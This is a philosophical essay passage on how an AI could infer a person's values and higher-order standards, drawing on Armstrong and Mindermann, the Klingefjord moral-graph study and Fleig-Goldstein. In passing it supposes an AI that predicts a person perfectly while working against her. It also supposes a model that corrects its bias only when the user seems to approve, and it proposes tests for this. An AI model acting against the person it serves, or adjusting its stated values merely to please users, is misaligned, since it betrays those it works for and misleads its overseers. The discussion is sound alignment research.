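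Scientists usually deal with a surplus of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function, and found that several absurd descriptions do very well. Applied to Ana, they look like this:

| Description | What Ana values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows her policy regardless of value |
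| Greedy | Whatever act she performs, at 1, and all others at 0 | Takes the act with the highest immediate value |
| Anti-greedy | Whatever act she performs, at −1, and all others at 0 | Takes the act with the lowest immediate value |
| Mirror image | The opposite of her real values | Reverses her values, then chooses as the real Ana would |

Each description predicts every gift correctly. The first three are degenerate, because they consist of Ana's policy plus a few lines of code. Any correct description must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than these three. The mirror image is about as long as the reasonable description, since it only adds two minus signs.

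The reasonable description is probably longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how biased Ana is, and where. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's values and errors would have to include such details. This part of the argument is informal, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable description. The results also depend on using an ordinary programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long.

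### Adding a second order

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss only one order of values, but we can repeat their construction one level up. Suppose an observer sees Ana pay the near clinic, read about the distant one, and pay the distant clinic from then on. All of these descriptions fit:

| First order | Second order | Values her criteria favour |
|---|---|---|
| Likes treating patients and picks the better clinic | Likes equal weights and moves towards them | Equal concern for all patients |
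| Dislikes treating patients and picks the worse clinic | Likes equal weights and moves towards them | Equal dislike of treating any patient |
| Likes treating patients and picks the better clinic | Dislikes equal weights but moves towards them | Weights as unequal as possible |
| Dislikes treating patients and picks the worse clinic | Dislikes equal weights but moves towards them | Weights as unequal as possible |

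If Ana dislikes treating patients, her weights start at −8 and −2. The near clinic is then worth −8 and the distant one −6, and she chooses the near clinic because she picks the option with the lower value. After reading, her weights are −8 and −8, so the distant clinic falls to −24 and she switches to it.

If Ana dislikes equal weights, her higher-order utility is −H. V1 then scores 6 and V2 scores 3, so her move from V1 to V2 lowers her score. −H has no maximum, because it keeps rising as the weights move further apart. An AI system could therefore be right about everything Ana values now and still conclude that her rational values are extremely partial. Adding a third order, for the standards by which she judges H, would give eight such descriptions.

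The greedy description also has a second-order version, in which Ana's only standard for values is to have whatever values she is about to have. By that standard, the drug in her coffee and the clinic's advertising improve her values just as much as a good argument does. Nothing that happens to her counts as a distortion, so her rational values are whatever values she ends up with. Ku's compression requirement was meant to stop an interpreter from finding a separate reason for every mood change, but the greedy standard doesn't need a list of reasons, because it refers to the policy, which the description has to contain anyway.

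### What Ku's requirements add

Besides using behaviour and simplicity, Ku's AI system looks inside the brain, which it must interpret charitably. Looking inside helps because the system might find a quantity that rises with the number of patients a gift would treat, and a process that compares two such quantities before Ana pays. The indifferent description doesn't account for that process, so Ku's demand for an ambitious explanation counts against it. That demand also counts against the greedy descriptions, because they leave out whatever Ana's brain does when she notices the gap between her weights.

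An interpreter can call the two quantities "value" and say that Ana picks the best, or give the mirror image, calling them "disvalue" and saying that she picks the worst. Every physical transition stays the same, so tracking and compression can't separate the two readings. Only charity can, because the mirrored Ana does as badly as possible by her own values. But charity alone would favour the greedy description, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann calculate, an agent who values exactly what she does never falls short of her values.

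Ku can therefore exclude every absurd description above, but only by combining her requirements, and nothing in Ana's brain determines how much each should count. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the assumptions an observer needs to infer values from behaviour, and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Charity is one. Ku can accept this result, since she offers her requirements as a theory of what values *are*, but it means that no amount of data would reveal a mistake in them. An AI system that used the mirrored assumption would predict Ana's behaviour perfectly while working against her.

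Charity also requires a standard of good reasoning, and people disagree about that standard. In the Allais paradox, many people make choices between gambles that conflict with expected utility theory. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. If Ku's AI system scores people by expected utility, it will treat considered caution about risk as an error. It could instead score each person by her own decision criteria, but it would first have to find them, and charity is one of the tools it uses to do that.

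People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. They hope that a small set of these assumptions and enough data would suffice to learn the rest.

### Are values in the person or in a model of her?

The commenter who used a thermostat to question Ku's account of reference thought she was looking for preferences in the wrong place. The commenter proposed inferring them from many kinds of data about people, using a model that predicts only human-scale facts. On this view, preferences are parts of a story we tell to understand a person, so they belong to our model and not to the person's brain as such. An AI system would work out human values and its picture of the world together, rather than finding the values first and then fitting them in.

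Ku had no objection to using such data in practice, but she suspected that the commenter believed only microphysical states exist. She described herself as a functionalist or reductionist, so desires are real on her view. In a separate exchange about consciousness, she defended reductionism as the more charitable view because it lets us interpret much of what people say as true, even if they would have to revise some of it. The same reasoning would support taking Ana at her word when she talks about what she wants.

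Realism doesn't help with the mirror image, though, because the states in Ana's brain are equally real whether we call them likes or dislikes. Ku can say that they *are* likes because part of a like's role is to make sense of what the person does, but then her definition settles the matter. The commenter could reach the same answer by choosing the more useful story.

The two views differ on cases like Ana's wariness about remaking herself, which might be one of her standards or mere sluggishness. For Ku, the answer depends on Ana's brain, while for the commenter it could depend on what the model is for. A model meant to predict next month's donations can treat the wariness as sluggishness, but one meant to advise her on changing her life should take into account whether she stands by it. Ku's view suits her own project better, since an AI system's answer about what Ana ought to value shouldn't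 depend on what the system is trying to predict. But her view requires facts about Ana's brain to settle the question, and sometimes they may not.

The commenter wants people to be modelled by their own standards, but the AI system needs some interpretation of Ana before it can know what her standards are. If it started with a mistaken interpretation, it would get her standards wrong, and the original interpretation might satisfy those mistaken standards.

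### What people report about their own standards

Finding a person's considered values may be easier if the brain keeps them separate from other influences on choice. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a forum post, describes a theory in which three systems contribute to choice. A model-based system predicts the results of actions, a model-free system repeats what worked before, and a Pavlovian system approaches pleasant things and avoids unpleasant ones. If an experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for cheese and then poisons the cheese, the model-free system still favours pressing the lever. The post suggests that people might, on reflection, accept only the model-based system's values as their own.

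This would give an AI system a physical place to look, but the AI would still need a reason to treat the other systems as sources of error. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that someone might point out, after we had discarded those systems, that love and friendship had been in them. One reader doubted that the theory's evidence came from the brain, since much of it seemed to come from behaviour. A model-based system that plans well may not evaluate its own values, so it isn't yet a higher-order criterion.

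The psychologist Keith Stanovich brought Frankfurt's hierarchy into research on rationality. He describes a smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. She forms this second-order preference by modeling a better set of preferences, perhaps one that takes her whole life into account, and it can compete with her craving. In "Higher-Order Preferences and the Master Rationality Motive" (2008), Stanovich separates the ability to form such preferences from the motive to make the two orders of preference agree. If he is right, counting the smokers who quit would underestimate how many have a standard against smoking, because some have the standard but little of the motive.

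Asking smokers whether they would prefer not to want cigarettes would overestimate how many have that preference. Someone may say so because it is the proper thing to say, or because she thinks it is good to think so. We could try to check by asking whether people who say this do well in life, but "doing well" already depends on some set of values. Self-reports are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

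Armstrong later proposed a research agenda for using such imperfect material. It builds a utility function out of a person's partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in a few respects, and her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences. Ana's preference for a near patient over a distant one is partial, and her view that distance shouldn't count is a meta-preference. The description of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* classes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring values from behaviour. The AI system does most of the inferring, but people must supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis.

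The agenda therefore adds its normative assumptions openly, which is a sensible response to Armstrong's own theorem. It also has to set the relative weight of the two kinds of preference. If Ana's meta-preference gets little weight, the synthesis will leave her partial to her neighbours, and if it gets a lot, her present attachments will hardly matter. Ku faces a similar choice when she weights the continuations.

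### Asking which value is wiser

The largest body of direct evidence comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. They recruited a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters had. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering.

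The interview aimed to get past slogans and produce a "values card", a list of what a person attends to when choosing. The person sees attending to these things as part of living well. Two people who say they value honesty may get different cards if one attends to the limits of her evidence and the other to how a listener might misunderstand her. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

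GPT-4 next wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that context only. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They then ranked the values with PageRank, which also counts indirect support, so a vote for A over B helps D if other people thought D wiser than A.

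Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Each person also saw their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which following the judgments from each value to a wiser one led back to the start. This is limited evidence of consistency, because the arrows cover at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values.

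Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might replace the old one because it clarifies what was important about it, or balances it against something else that matters. This kind of comparison has the right form for a higher-order criterion because it ranks values without using those same values to score their consequences. Ordinary people can compare values in this way in about 15 minutes.

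But many different criteria could have produced these votes. If Ana voted that V2 is wiser than V1, she might be applying H, or she might think that any increase in concern for distant patients is an improvement. A question about weights of 8 and 20 would distinguish the two, because H scores that pair at −21 while the other standard ranks it above V2. With three stories each, no participant answered enough questions to reveal her criteria, and the graph combines everyone's answers.

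The votes may also partly reflect how persuasive the stories were. GPT-4 wrote each story to present the change as a gain in wisdom, as the researchers defined it, and they acknowledge that participants may have meant something different by "wiser". They also call for more research on how far a convincing story can sway people. A good control would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story in which someone moves the opposite way. If majorities approved of both, the arrows would be weak evidence of anyone's standards.

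The participants' judgments about their own cards are better evidence in one respect, because they concern values the participants hold. Someone who sees another value placed above hers and calls that fair is applying a standard to herself. But this is still only a judgment, and nobody checked whether she later chose by the wiser value.

One result is relevant to Paul's problem of values that people can't appreciate in advance. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more participants gave their judgments, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests that people without an experience can sometimes recognise the wisdom of those who have had it. It is a single example, and all the participants were American.

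Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging because it would select "the fat middle of wisdom" and discard what people have learned. Ku's procedure also averages, but its weights depend on the person's own criteria. Ku now has to assume the evidence about those criteria. The moral graph might supply some of it if each person answered far more questions.

### Language models

A developer can inspect and rerun every step of a language model's computation, whereas Ku had to assume a complete causal model of the brain. This access hasn't made a model's values easy to identify. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, reviews attempts to find beliefs in a model's internal states with probes, which are small classifiers trained on those states. The probes failed to generalise even to negated sentences. He expects identifying beliefs and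 desires inside AI systems to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

He also gives little weight to what a system says about itself, because a robot committed to harming people might claim to be committed to protecting them. He proposes setting a goal and watching how the system responds as an experimenter tightens or loosens its constraints, such as its memory, its time or the accuracy of its information. If the system keeps changing its strategy so that it always does as well as its constraints allow, it has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards the goal. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment to the goal, and that the constraints under which it breaks down show how strong the commitment is.

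His examples come close to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Two starving vegans on a desert island both eat meat. One thinks it is wrong and gives in, while the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. They behave alike, but a drug that increased grit would stop only the first from eating meat. So an intervention can distinguish failing to live up to a value from holding a different value.

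This works if we already know that the drug removes an obstacle. Without that assumption, an observer could say that the drug gave the first vegan a new value, and her behaviour before and after would fit that description equally well. Fleig-Goldstein also suggests vegan documentaries as an intervention, and those could plausibly either remove an obstacle or add a new value. His test also needs normative assumptions, although modest ones that most people would share.

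He gives examples of language models' behaviour but no systematic tests. GPT-3 would agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4, also an old model by now, kept to 6, which he takes as a sign of a limited commitment to rational norms. Several image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another. The apologies were no evidence that the systems held a standard, because they did not affect what the systems did next.

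A meta-reflective capacity is still not a higher-order criterion for values, because it concerns how to decide, and the experimenter fixes the goal by which its success is measured. A chess program that switched to deeper search whenever it got more memory would have the capacity without evaluating whether winning at chess is worthwhile. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a sufficiently resourceful toaster would be committed to making toast. But he also draws a distinction that Ku needs, between being disposed to change and thinking that one ought to. Someone may be disposed to become a compulsive user of social media without thinking she should, so a regular tendency for values to change in some direction doesn't prove that there is a standard by which they ought to change.

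To test whether a model has criteria for its values, a researcher would have to let it change something that works like those values. She could ask it to divide donations between near and distant clinics, point out that it favours the near ones, and then let it write the standing instructions for its own later sessions. She should separately record its statements about impartiality, the instructions it writes, and how it divides the money under them, then repeat the test with a user who plainly prefers the near clinics. If the model corrects the bias only when the user seems to approve, its only standard may be pleasing the user.

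In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse the document's core values after careful reflection. But it acknowledges that training on the document shapes any such endorsement, so it doesn't treat endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right. This caution seems justified, because the training that gives a model its values may also give it the standards by which it judges them. Researchers could test this by training several copies of a model on different constitutions, some of them clearly worse. If every copy endorsed its own constitution, we could infer from its endorsement only which constitution it had been trained on. If the copies with worse constitutions objected to them, and acted on their objections when they could revise their instructions, that would be some evidence that they had standards that didn't simply come from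 those documents.
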